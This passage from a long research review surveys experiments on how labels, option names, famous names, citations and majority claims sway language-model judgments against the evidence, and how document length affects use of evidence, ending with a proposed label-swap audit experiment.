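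In practice, software usually picks the past cases, so Yao and colleagues had a keyword search choose three from a store of 780. Marking all three as approvals instead of denials raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 71.0 points. When they instead flipped every stored decision, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the flipped ones. This shift was smaller, probably because the three retrieved cases could include both approvals and denials. It was still 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request.

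Flipping the stored decisions produced no detectable shift in Opus or Sol. But retrieving past cases with correct decisions lowered their agreement with the annotators by 19.7 and 15.4 points, respectively, compared with using no past cases, so checking the stored decisions for errors would not have prevented the drop.

### Words that introduce a passage

A label can indicate how to take a passage instead of stating a conclusion. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave four models 500 multiple-choice questions and added a false statement to each, such as "The answer is (B)", changing only the word that introduced it. Without the false statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4 per cent of the questions correctly. The table shows how often it gave the false answer.

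| Introductory word | GPT-5.5 gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% |
| None | 72.4% |
| "Evidence:" | 71.6% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% |

The gap between the most and least effective words was 84 points for GPT-5.5 and 56 to 81 points for the other three models.

Most of GPT-5.5's gap comes from "Example:", which lowered the rate by 61 points compared with no introductory word, while "Instruction:" raised it by 23. Discounting an example is reasonable, because it need not apply to the question. A model might also interpret "Instruction: The answer is (B)" as an order to answer B. The gap therefore reflects both trust in a source and different interpretations of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, the made-up word "Zorple:" had the highest rate, 88.4 per cent, which suggests that this model was not ranking sources by authority.

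The false statement is itself a label, because it states a conclusion the model could otherwise work out from the question. It had much less influence when the model had to do arithmetic, and GPT-5.5 never adopted the answer from a misleading earlier solution on those problems. The introductory word also had less influence when the false answer was part of a short background passage, which is closer to a real document. In that case, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 39.4 per cent of the time after "Reference:" and 23.2 per cent after "Example:", a gap of 16 points.

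One label can also weaken the effect of another. A statement introduced by "Reference:" had a rate of 82.6 per cent on its own but 28.2 per cent inside a passage marked "Example:". In an audit, a heading such as "Sample findings" might similarly make a model discount everything below it, including passages that cite a reliable source.

### Option names and their definitions

Users often ask a model to sort documents into categories that they have named and defined. A manufacturer might define a "critical" supplier as one that has missed two repairs in a row, which is not what the word usually means. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested whether answers follow the name or the definition. It used four *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Three were versions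 of LAYA, and the fourth was VON.

On ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, one LAYA model was 85 per cent accurate when given each option's name and definition, and 86 per cent accurate with names alone. With letters in place of the names, it was 80 per cent accurate, so it could use the definitions, but they didn't improve accuracy when it had the names. When each option had another option's name, accuracy fell to 14 per cent.

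In a second test, the researchers generated support tickets and stated the rule for handling them only in the definitions of the options. The same LAYA model was 74 per cent accurate when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89 per cent accurate when they were called A and B. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that scored the same options, improved from 79 to 91 per cent. This is better evidence of a label effect than the collapse to 14 per cent, because a request is ambiguous when a name contradicts its definition. Here the names and definitions did not conflict, and the meaningful names still lowered accuracy.

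VON's accuracy was the same under every set of names because its software passes only the definitions to the model, whereas LAYA's puts each option's name in front of its definition. Azizi and colleagues changed that one line of code in each system, removing the names from LAYA's input and adding them to VON's, and left the models unchanged. LAYA's answers stopped depending on the names, while VON's accuracy fell from 85 to 23 per cent when names contradicted definitions. Names are useful cues on ordinary tasks, however, and without them LAYA's accuracy on those tasks fell from 85 to 81 per cent.

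Telling LAYA to ignore the names raised its accuracy on the support tickets by 1.4 points, while replacing the names with letters raised it by 15.1 points. When names contradicted definitions, the AUC of LAYA's confidence scores was 0.24. It was usually more confident when it was wrong, so users could not rely on its confidence to catch the errors.

These results do not show that LAYA ignored the tickets, because a definition is a rule for judging a case, not evidence about the case. However, there is some sign that it did, since its answer matched the one it would have given without a ticket 63 per cent of the time with meaningful names, compared with 52 per cent with letters.

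### Names that bring facts from memory

A model that recognizes a person's name can supply a conclusion that the name itself doesn't state. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about 995 public figures and had three models record each person's occupation, age bracket and country, using only what the text said or clearly implied. They then gave the models the same texts with other names, including invented ones. Some texts contradicted the facts about the public figure. Others omitted those facts, so the correct answer was "cannot determine".

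No model ever gave a memorised answer that the text contradicted. When the text didn't contain the answer, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the memorised occupation 17.0 per cent of the time, the age bracket 14.9 per cent and the country 6.8 per cent. For example, it classified Sheryl Crow as an entertainer from a sentence about long walks and a vegetable garden. It never filled in an answer for invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" on these three questions.

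The unsupported answers were true of the famous person 98.6 per cent of the time, so someone checking them against an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all of them. They are still errors, because the task was to record what was in the text, and the person in the text might only share the famous person's name.

Threatening to remove inaccurate annotators raised the effect on occupation by 8.7 points, and promising a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4. A reminder that the person might share a name with someone famous eliminated the effect, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. But the reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, even when the text made the person's gender clear. Its accuracy on that question fell from 85.9 to 77.7 per cent.

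The effect also appeared in judgments that had no answer to remember. When Wang and Song asked for a leadership score from 1 to 10 based on a note about an applicant's hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average score by 0.28 points, although Gemini had never filled in a fact from memory.

An experiment that only paired labels with contrary evidence would have found no problem with any of the three models. This suggests adding a version of the audit without the pages about gauges and repairs. A model might then base its answer on the supplier's identity or the rating, without indicating that the evidence was missing.

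### Texts that contain the answer

Researchers can also delete a label to see how much a program relied on it. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, studied programs that infer personality from writing. One of their datasets held posts by 8,600 members of an internet forum about personality. It sorted the members using Myers-Briggs, a popular but scientifically doubtful scheme of 16 personality types with names such as INTJ. Members often discussed their own types, so a post could contain the type the program was supposed to infer.

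The researchers replaced the type names, 1.6 per cent of all words, with a placeholder. To check that any change came from losing those particular words, they made another version with the same proportion of random words masked. They then trained classifiers on each version. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* that performance dropped sharply without the type names.

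Masking did not remove all the clues. In the masked posts, the placeholder was the strongest sign of an extravert, presumably because extraverts' posts had contained more type names. Terms from a rival personality scheme also remained. An experimenter who blanks out words such as "critical" throughout an audit could leave a similar clue, because the number of blanks would still indicate how bad the findings were.

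Saeteros and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of the posts, so they measured how much the type names help a classifier learn, whereas a swap measures how much a single trained model relies on a label. A classifier trained on the original posts might do much worse on masked posts than one trained without the names.

### Citations and majorities

Companies often use language models as judges to choose the better of two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven such judges and eight typed decision models with cues that should not matter. They measured the share of verdicts that changed when they added a cue and subtracted the share that changed when they resent the original prompt.

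One cue was a sentence claiming that 60 to 90 per cent of people preferred the worse answer. It changed between 1 and 6 of every 100 verdicts by the five language models from 2026, compared with 15 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For typed decision models, the figure ranged from 3 to 27. Two of the most affected, at 26 and 27, were built on Qwen3.8-27B, for which the figure was only 6. Converting it to a typed decision model increased the effect of the majority claim, but the study can't establish whether this was due to the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation.

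The other cue was a fake citation. Adding one to an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it and all five 2026 judges less likely to. For the typical 2026 judge, accuracy rose from 67 to 89 per cent when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 31 per cent when it was on the better one. An experimenter who added the citation only to the worse answer would have concluded that fake citations make judges more accurate.

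The judges may have been right to be suspicious of the citations. One citation, used to support an answer about the life cycle of birds, attributed a remark about a young bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. Lukassen and colleagues note that testing whether the judges distrust sources in general would require real citations.

The effect of a source label can also depend on what the experimenter measures. Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told they had written it than when told another model had. But when the answer was wrong, they corrected it every time under either label. Reading a judge's explanation can't replace such comparisons, because the explanation may omit a source tag that affected the judgment.

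### Comparing the sizes

The table gives the largest and smallest effects in each experiment, in percentage points. The outcomes differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Change of label | Outcome | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions from "deny" to "approve" (Yao and colleagues) | Approvals | 51.9 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | −7.9 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| "Example:" to "Instruction:" before a bare false statement (Zhu and colleagues) | False answers | 84.2 (GPT-5.5) | 53.4 (Llama-3-8B) |
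| Correct option names to contradictory ones, ordinary tasks (Azizi and colleagues) | Loss of accuracy | 74.3 (a LAYA model) | 0 (VON) |
| Invented name to famous one, text silent (Wang and Song) | Remembered occupations | 17.0 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 0 (two models) |
| Invented name to famous one, text contradicts memory (Wang and Song) | Remembered occupations | 0 | 0 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer (Lukassen and colleagues) | Verdicts changed beyond chance | 27 (Clef) | 1 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

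Labels had the largest effect where they nearly gave the answer, either by naming the option or by marking as reliable a statement that did. They had less effect where the model had to calculate or where the text plainly contradicted them. In most of the tests of typed decision models, cues flipped 30 per cent of the verdicts to which the model gave a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. Yao and colleagues chose close cases, so their figures probably overstate how often past decisions would change the answer to an ordinary request.

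More capable models can still be swayed by labels, and a model's result on one kind of label is a poor guide to its result on another. In the refund experiment, the larger Claude and GPT models followed labels less than the smaller ones, but GPT-5.5 had a wider gap between introductory words than two small open models.

### What a swap can and cannot settle

Swapping the rating gives direct evidence that the rating itself changes the model's answer, rather than a heading that usually accompanies it. The findings are the same in both versions, so an experimenter can measure the label's effect without scoring the findings for severity. Comparing the two versions of each audit can also identify which audits get an answer that depends on the rating, whereas a regression gives only an average weight.

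That advantage depends on changing only the label. In the first version of their support-ticket test, Azizi and colleagues gave one option a full definition and described the other as "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters A and B then changed one LAYA model's accuracy by 6.6 points, which looked like a bias toward one letter. When both options had full definitions, the difference fell to 0.2 points, so the model had apparently been biased toward whichever option had the more specific description.

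Artificial conflicts can also be implausible. A well-kept archive would rarely contain three near-identical past cases that were all decided wrongly, so a model may respond to their labels differently than it would in ordinary work. For audits, experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing reports with borderline findings, so that either rating is believable.

Whether a label effect is too large still depends on the label's validity. DeepSeek's 39-point effect would be far too large if the company's past decisions were often wrong, but it might be too small if they were nearly always right in cases that the written policy leaves open.

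## What changes as the document gets longer

Most of the label effects measured so far come from inputs of a page or two. In an 80-page audit, the front-page rating is still one word and easy to find, but the findings are scattered. If the findings get harder to combine as documents get longer, but the rating stays as easy to read, the label's weight relative to the evidence should rise.

The hypothesis would be false if the label effect did not grow relative to the evidence effect as documents got longer. This might happen if a model used scattered findings as well in 80 pages as in five. It might also happen if the rating lost influence as fast as the findings did, since a model could also overlook one word at the start of 50,000 tokens.

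An archive of real audits can't settle this question, because long audits differ from short ones in other ways. They probably rest on more inspection work, which could make their ratings more valid and justify relying on them more. They also have more room to repeat the verdict. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased copies of one piece of evidence often persuaded models almost as much as separate documents did, so repetition alone might lead a model to give a verdict more weight.

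### Finding evidence and using it

Early research on long inputs focused on where the evidence was. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models had the most trouble with information near the middle of the input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed that difficulty by putting the evidence at the beginning and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. They also checked whether the models could recite the evidence exactly.

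At the greatest length, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24 per cent. On a simpler task, adding three of fifty listed numbers, its accuracy fell by more than half within about 7,000 tokens, while exact recitation fell by only 8 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space instead of essays, and when the model was blocked from attending to the filler at all, which left only a greater distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 filler tokens blocked, Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task.

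A model in this state can still locate the findings but reasons poorly with them. It would have less trouble with a rating, which it only has to read. That fits the hypothesis, but these are small models from 2024 or earlier. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on one of them.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put Shakespeare's plays in front of mathematics and science problems, and five models wrote between 14 and 66 per cent less reasoning than for the same problems alone. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell by 2.5 to 10 points. On the science questions, accuracy did not fall for Gemini 3 Flash but fell by 21 points for gpt-oss-120b. In a closer study of two of the models, the losses were mostly on medium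 and hard problems.

The models mainly cut back on checking. With the plays present, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12 per cent shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36 per cent shorter after it. The plays also made the model more confident. Rodionov and colleagues took unfinished reasoning that it had written with the plays present and asked it to rate its confidence with and without the plays. It gave the top rating in 41 per cent of cases without them and in 85 per cent with 16,000 tokens of them. Asking for more thorough reasoning did not close the gap.

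A front-page rating already supplies a possible answer, so a model that checks less might keep it more often. Rodionov and colleagues did not test labels, though, and a model can easily dismiss their Shakespeare filler as irrelevant, whereas the rest of an audit looks much like the findings that matter. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) hid contradictory statements among up to 2,048 similar sentences, or about 25,000 tokens. Models' ability to find the evidence was already breaking down at 128 sentences, or two to three pages at the same average sentence length.

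Tests of newer models show a large gap between finding one item and combining many. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, gave several models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on retrieving a requested item from a long conversation and 26 on combining information from long documents. Kimi-K2.5 scored 88 on retrieval and 40 on combining. The combining test may be harder at any length, and a limit of 4,000 output tokens may have cut some reasoning short.

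*Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) found that all eight reasoning models it tested fell to chance as problems required more steps of deduction. The hardest problem had 22 steps and an input of 62,000 tokens, so this result also does not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### Comparing the same question under four conditions

To separate these explanations, an experimenter can ask the same question with different amounts of material. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used four conditions:

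- no evidence, only the question
- isolated evidence, only the passages that support the answer
- full context, the complete document
- retrieved evidence, a few passages picked by search software

The first condition measures what the model can answer from memory or by guessing. The second measures what it can do once someone has found the evidence for it. The protocol then expresses the score in either of the other conditions, S_c, as a share of the possible gain:

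Recovered share = (S_c − S_none) / (S_isolated − S_none)

If a model scores 0.2 with no evidence, 0.8 with isolated evidence and 0.5 with the full document, it recovers half of the gain from isolated evidence. The formula works only if isolated evidence improves the score. For Qwen2.5-14B, isolated evidence did not improve the score in 9 of the 38 groups of questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. All nine groups contained comparison questions, which the model could often answer without evidence.

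The table gives Qwen2.5-14B's results on invented documents of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and on two existing question sets. Scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The shares are averages over groups of questions, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from the other columns.

| Questions | No evidence | Isolated evidence | Full context | Retrieved evidence | Share recovered, full context | Share recovered, retrieved |
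|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Full documents worked better than retrieved passages on the two existing sets, where the search often missed part of the evidence. Four other open models showed the same pattern.

Xia also varied document length and the position of the evidence in the invented documents. The results may support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to, because a model that received only about the last 4,800 tokens of every document would produce almost exactly the same numbers. Qwen2.5-14B recovered 1.00 of the gain at 4,000 tokens, 0.60 at 8,000, 0.30 at 16,000 and 0.16 at 32,000, so the share roughly halved with each doubling of length from 8,000 tokens on. At 32,000 tokens, the model recovered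 all of the gain when the evidence was in the last tenth of the document, 0.43 when it was in the tenth before that, and almost nothing when it was earlier. Two other models showed much the same pattern.

Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so the idea that the input was cut off is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the length curve reflects the missing text and doesn't measure how models use evidence they have received. The cut-off would also lower the full-context score for invented documents in the table. An experimenter can test for it by asking the model to quote the first line of the document. This test matters for labels too, because a cut-off would remove a front-page rating and reduce its label effect to zero.

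### Real documents of a hundred pages

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same four conditions to real PDFs, including reports, manuals and research papers. Excluding single-page charts, the documents averaged 102 pages. The table gives accuracy on 1,452 test questions for five of the nine models. The last column applies Xia's formula to the scores.

| Model | Question only | Supporting pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages | Share recovered, all pages |
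|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 0.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 0.70 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2% | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% | 0.66 |

The strongest models recovered nearly all of the gain, though the single-page charts raise every share because, for them, "all pages" and "supporting pages" are the same page. Sourati and colleagues also broke down the results for the other questions by document length. For GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models tested, reading all pages beat reading three retrieved pages by 5 to 8 points in documents of up to 100 pages, but by only 1.6 to 3.5 points in longer ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with all pages than with three retrieved pages in documents over 20 pages, and 11.5 points worse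 in those over 100.

Retrieval also became less reliable with length. The search software used for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra placed 88 per cent of the supporting pages in its top three for documents of up to 20 pages, and 79 per cent for documents of 101 to 300 pages. The advantage of reading every page shrank even though worse retrieval should have increased it, which suggests that accuracy fell even faster with all pages than with retrieved ones.

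Even when the three retrieved pages included all the supporting ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower than with the supporting pages alone. It usually cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points in the same comparison.

These results are encouraging for current models, but they are weaker evidence about the audit than the page counts suggest. About 85 per cent of the questions on multi-page documents had their evidence on a single page, whereas the audit requires three findings from different places. Also, no model read a long document in one go, because Sourati and colleagues split anything over eight pages into batches and had the model combine its notes from each. With an audit, the model could easily note the rating in the first batch, but it would note the gauges in later batches only if it recognized, without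 seeing the other findings, that they mattered.

### A tendency to answer "no"

A model may use the evidence in a long document and still give the wrong answer, because the document's length has changed its general tendency to say "yes" or "no". *When Long Contexts Break Logic* (Sainath, ICLR 2026 workshop) introduces a test for this called *matched-prior subtraction*. The test compares each prompt with a control that has the same length and format but leaves out the content of the evidence. The control measures the model's tendency without the evidence, and subtracting this from the model's answer to the full prompt leaves the effect of the evidence.

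Suppose a model reads a short audit with serious findings and gives log odds of 1.0 that the supplier will fail, a probability of 73 per cent. With neutral text in place of the findings, the log odds are −0.5. In an 80-page version of the audit, the log odds are −0.5 with the findings and −2.0 without them. The model now predicts that the supplier won't fail, so its accuracy drops, but the findings still raise the log odds by 1.5. The model needs a lower threshold for predicting failure, and helping it find the evidence would not fix the problem.

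Sainath tested three open models on logic problems with irrelevant text between the premises and the question. Many apparent failures of reasoning, including some in which the models had the right premises, were due to this kind of bias. When the premises were supplied, correcting the threshold raised accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.93 on several types of problem. But the size of the correction depended on whether the evidence was at the front, middle or end, or interleaved with other text. A single threshold would therefore not work for real audits, in which the findings can be anywhere.

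### Short guides to long material

If models struggle to organize a long text, short guides to it should help more as the text grows. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* with streams of news articles that mixed several stories. They gave models the articles with or without a *structural cue* for each event, a short record of the people, place, result and causes involved. They also varied the number of articles per event from one to ten.

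One task was to sort the articles by topic. For models with one to four billion parameters, the cues made no difference with one article per event, but raised the score by 2.4 points with three, 3.8 with five and 4.4 with ten. That is the pattern the length hypothesis predicts. Models with 70 billion parameters or more gained only about one point, regardless of the number of articles. If labels work the same way, their advantage in long documents may be largest in weak models.

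The second task, multiple-choice questions about events, did not follow the pattern. Small models gained 9.6 points with one article per event and 6.6 with ten. These gains are also hard to interpret because the researchers took the correct answers from the cues' fields, so a cue could contain the answer. An unorganized list of the same facts provided 5.0 of the 8.0 points that Gemma-2-2B gained from the cues, and 2.7 of the 5.6 that Qwen2.5-72B gained. By these figures, access to the facts mattered at least as much as their organization for the smaller model, and about as much for the larger, although Lee and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to organization.

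The cues lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on one type of question, which asked models to say which information was most recent. A list of clearly labeled events gives the model more candidates for "the latest", and it still has to compare the dates. In one case, a cue named several Israeli politicians, and the model chose one from an earlier event as the current deputy defence minister.

Xia and colleagues reported a stronger result in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*. Qwen3.5-Flash answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly from documents averaging 15,000 tokens. With a 460-token summary that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the particular question, it scored 93.0 without the document and 96.7 with it. Adding the summary to the document therefore raised the score by 24 points, compared with less than 4 for adding the document to the summary. Qwen's own 1,040-token summaries raised its score to 85.9,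 but its 140-token summaries lowered it to 69.3.

A summary written to answer a question is close to a label, because it may state the conclusion. But neither study included deliberately misleading short text, so a model that relied entirely on a good summary could get the same score as one that used it as a guide to the document. Scores were slightly lower with the shortest summaries. This is the only hint that a poor summary might keep the model from using evidence it could otherwise have used, and the difference could be due to chance.

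### Studies that come close

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted a claimed verdict at different positions in the material that a model used to judge another AI agent's work. The claim shifted the judgment most when it was in the opening instructions or a final message, and about half as much when it was in the middle of the agent's record. The claim in the middle was also presented as one of the agent's own messages, so the apparent speaker may explain part of the difference. On four of the five datasets, claims that the work had failed overturned more correct judgments than claims that it had succeeded. In an audit, the label "Unsatisfactory" might likewise have more influence than "Satisfactory".

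Models may switch between the label and the evidence instead of weighing both. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had four models check whether documents were up to date, using the full texts and a short record line. Gaps in the record led the models to miss problems they had caught from the texts alone. With a warning or a note not to rely fully on the record, three of them caught most or all of those problems again, but their false alarms also returned to about the level they had without the record. These three seem to have switched from the record to the texts. If length causes a similar switch, a model might use the findings fully up to some number of pages and then mostly follow the rating.

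No published study appears to have varied both the label and the evidence at several document lengths. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how an earlier score affects a model's new one, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compared true, reversed and placebo labels, but neither seems to have varied document length. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reviewed 11 standard tests of long inputs and found none that controlled the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding filler and the total length together.

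### The missing experiment

The experimenter starts with 200 borderline audits and makes four versions of each, as in a label swap, by pairing each of the two ratings with both mild and serious findings. They then produce each version at 5, 20 and 80 pages, once with the rating on the first page and once with it on the last. The question always comes at the end. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions of each audit.

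The findings are worded identically at every length, and each longer version keeps the filler from the shorter ones. The filler must look like the rest of an audit but have no bearing on whether the supplier will fail. Site history, definitions and descriptions of machinery would be suitable. Pages of passed checks would be unsuitable, because three faults among hundreds of passed checks are less worrying than three faults alone. Even a perfect reader's evidence effect would then rightly fall as the document got longer.

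The findings are also farther apart in the longer versions. Adding an 80-page version with the findings grouped just before the question would show how much of any change comes from their spacing and how much from length alone. Another version, with neutral text in place of the findings, would provide Sainath's control.

The table gives invented rates at which a model predicts that the supplier will fail. The first row is for a 5-page document, and the other four rows show possible results for an 80-page document.

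| Result | "Satisfactory", mild | "Satisfactory", serious | "Unsatisfactory", mild | "Unsatisfactory", serious | Label effect | Evidence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 20% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20 | 40 |
| Label effect rises | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| Evidence effect falls | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 25% | 35% | 65% | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| More "no" answers | 2% | 11% | 5% | 25% | 8.5 | 14.5 |

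At 5 pages, the label effect is half the evidence effect. The next three rows all support the hypothesis, because the ratio rises to 1, 2 and 4, but they call for different remedies. If only the label effect rises, the model still uses the findings but now gives the rating too much weight, unless ratings really are more valid in longer audits. If only the evidence effect falls, it may help to have the model copy out the relevant findings and then answer from the copy alone. In the study by Du and colleagues, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 36 to 67 per cent at about 26,000 tokens.

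We would expect both effects to change if a model reads long documents poorly and sensibly compensates by relying more on the rating, like the half-noise reader described earlier.

In the last row, both effects are much smaller in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale they are almost the same as at 5 pages, about 1.0 for the label and 1.8 for the evidence. The model has only become more likely to answer "no", so this result would count against the hypothesis.

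The 20-page versions show whether a change is gradual or sudden. Comparing ratings on the first and last pages helps explain the change, because a rating on page 1 gets farther from the question as the document grows, while one on the last page stays close. If the label effect rises only when the rating is on the last page, the model may be giving more weight to the most recent text. If the effect disappears only when the rating is on page 1, the experimenter should check whether the software cut off the beginning of the document.

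To test whether the label effect changes with document length, the experimenter calculates the effect for each audit at 5 pages and at 80 pages and takes the difference. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 200 audits has a standard error of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is about 10 percentage points. Detecting a change of 5 points with the same probability would take about 800 audits.

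Keeping the standard deviation to 0.5 requires more than one answer per version. With a single yes-or-no answer per version, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 0.71 when the rates are near 50 per cent. Five answers per version would reduce the part due to chance to 0.32, which leaves room within the 0.5 for real differences between audits. The 24 main versions would then require 24,000 answers and over half a billion input tokens, about three-quarters of them in the 80-page versions.

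## Recognizing a cue, using it and admitting to it

If a model's answers barely follow the findings in an 80-page audit, it may have missed them, or it may have read them correctly and given them little weight. A researcher can check whether the model can *identify* a cue by asking it how many gauges were past their calibration date. To test whether the cue *influences* the prediction, the researcher can change the number of overdue gauges from nine to one and see whether the prediction changes. The reasons the model gives show whether it *acknowledges* the cue. Some of these can occur without the others. For example, a model might report the gauge count correctly and cite the gauges as its reason, but base its prediction on the rating.

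### Two sources with different records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu compared identification with influence in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using 500 short invented scenarios and 13 models. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00. In eight earlier cases with known outcomes, one observer was right seven times, while the other was right four times, which is no better than chance.

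The researchers then swapped the two observers' records and changed nothing else. In separate conversations, they asked which observer had the better record and which location had better support. The swap effect is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the better record and 0 for one that makes the same choice either way.

They measured the effects of other cues in the same way. "Independence" compares two reports from separate observations with two that pass on the same observation. "Event time" compares a report about 12:00 with one about 08:00. In both cases, a trusted record describes the situation at 10:00. "Text order" compares placing the report before that record with placing it after. A negative value means the model favored whatever came last. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

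| Model | Identified the better record | Record swap | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
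| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models almost always identified the observer with the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice when the records were swapped, while GPT-6 Sol always did. Occasional failures to identify the better record don't explain the weak effects. In the scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B did so both times, the swap effect was still 0.7 points.

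The 99.5 per cent figure overstates how accurately Qwen3.8-27B could report the records. It gave both observers' exact scores only 36 per cent of the time, and when the two records were equal, it almost never chose the option for a tie. But a model only needs to rank the records to side with the better one, so these gaps can't explain the missing effect either. The lack of written reasoning might explain it, because the Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran on their providers' normal settings.

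A model's response to one cue is a poor guide to its response to another. GPT-5.4 mostly disregarded the observers' records but responded strongly to independence, and GPT-6 Sol did the opposite. The same cue can also matter in one arrangement and not in another. Although GPT-6 Sol mostly disregarded independence in the first test, its choices moved by 42 points in a second test of independence.

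That second test also included a messenger who only repeated a report. The repetition moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points, and an independent second observation moved them by 27 points in the same direction. Repeating a verdict throughout an audit might similarly increase its influence.

### Why the unresolved cases have no answer key

Nobody checks where the binder is at 14:00, so we can't tell from the text which observer is right. If we take the two records at face value and ignore everything else, the odds in favor of the better observer are (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A reader who relies on those odds should side with the better observer every time, and would be wrong in one case out of eight. But a reader might reasonably distrust a score based on eight cases, or give more weight to the trusted record from earlier in the day.

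Zhang and colleagues therefore measured only how the choices changed. When they added a trusted record of the situation at 14:00, which does settle the question, the models in the table answered correctly at least 96.8 per cent of the time.

A forced choice between two options can also exaggerate the differences between models. Suppose the other cues give one model log odds of 0.1 in favor of the upper cabinet and another model log odds of 3, and the observers' records add or subtract 2 in both. If each model gives its more likely answer, only the first reverses its choice when the records are swapped, although the records have the same weight in both. A swap effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model gives a cue no weight. Recording the probability of each answer would be a more sensitive test.

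### Getting a model to use what it knows

The researchers also tested three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios with material added just before the final question. The table gives the record-swap effect in percentage points.

| Added material | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
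| The same facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

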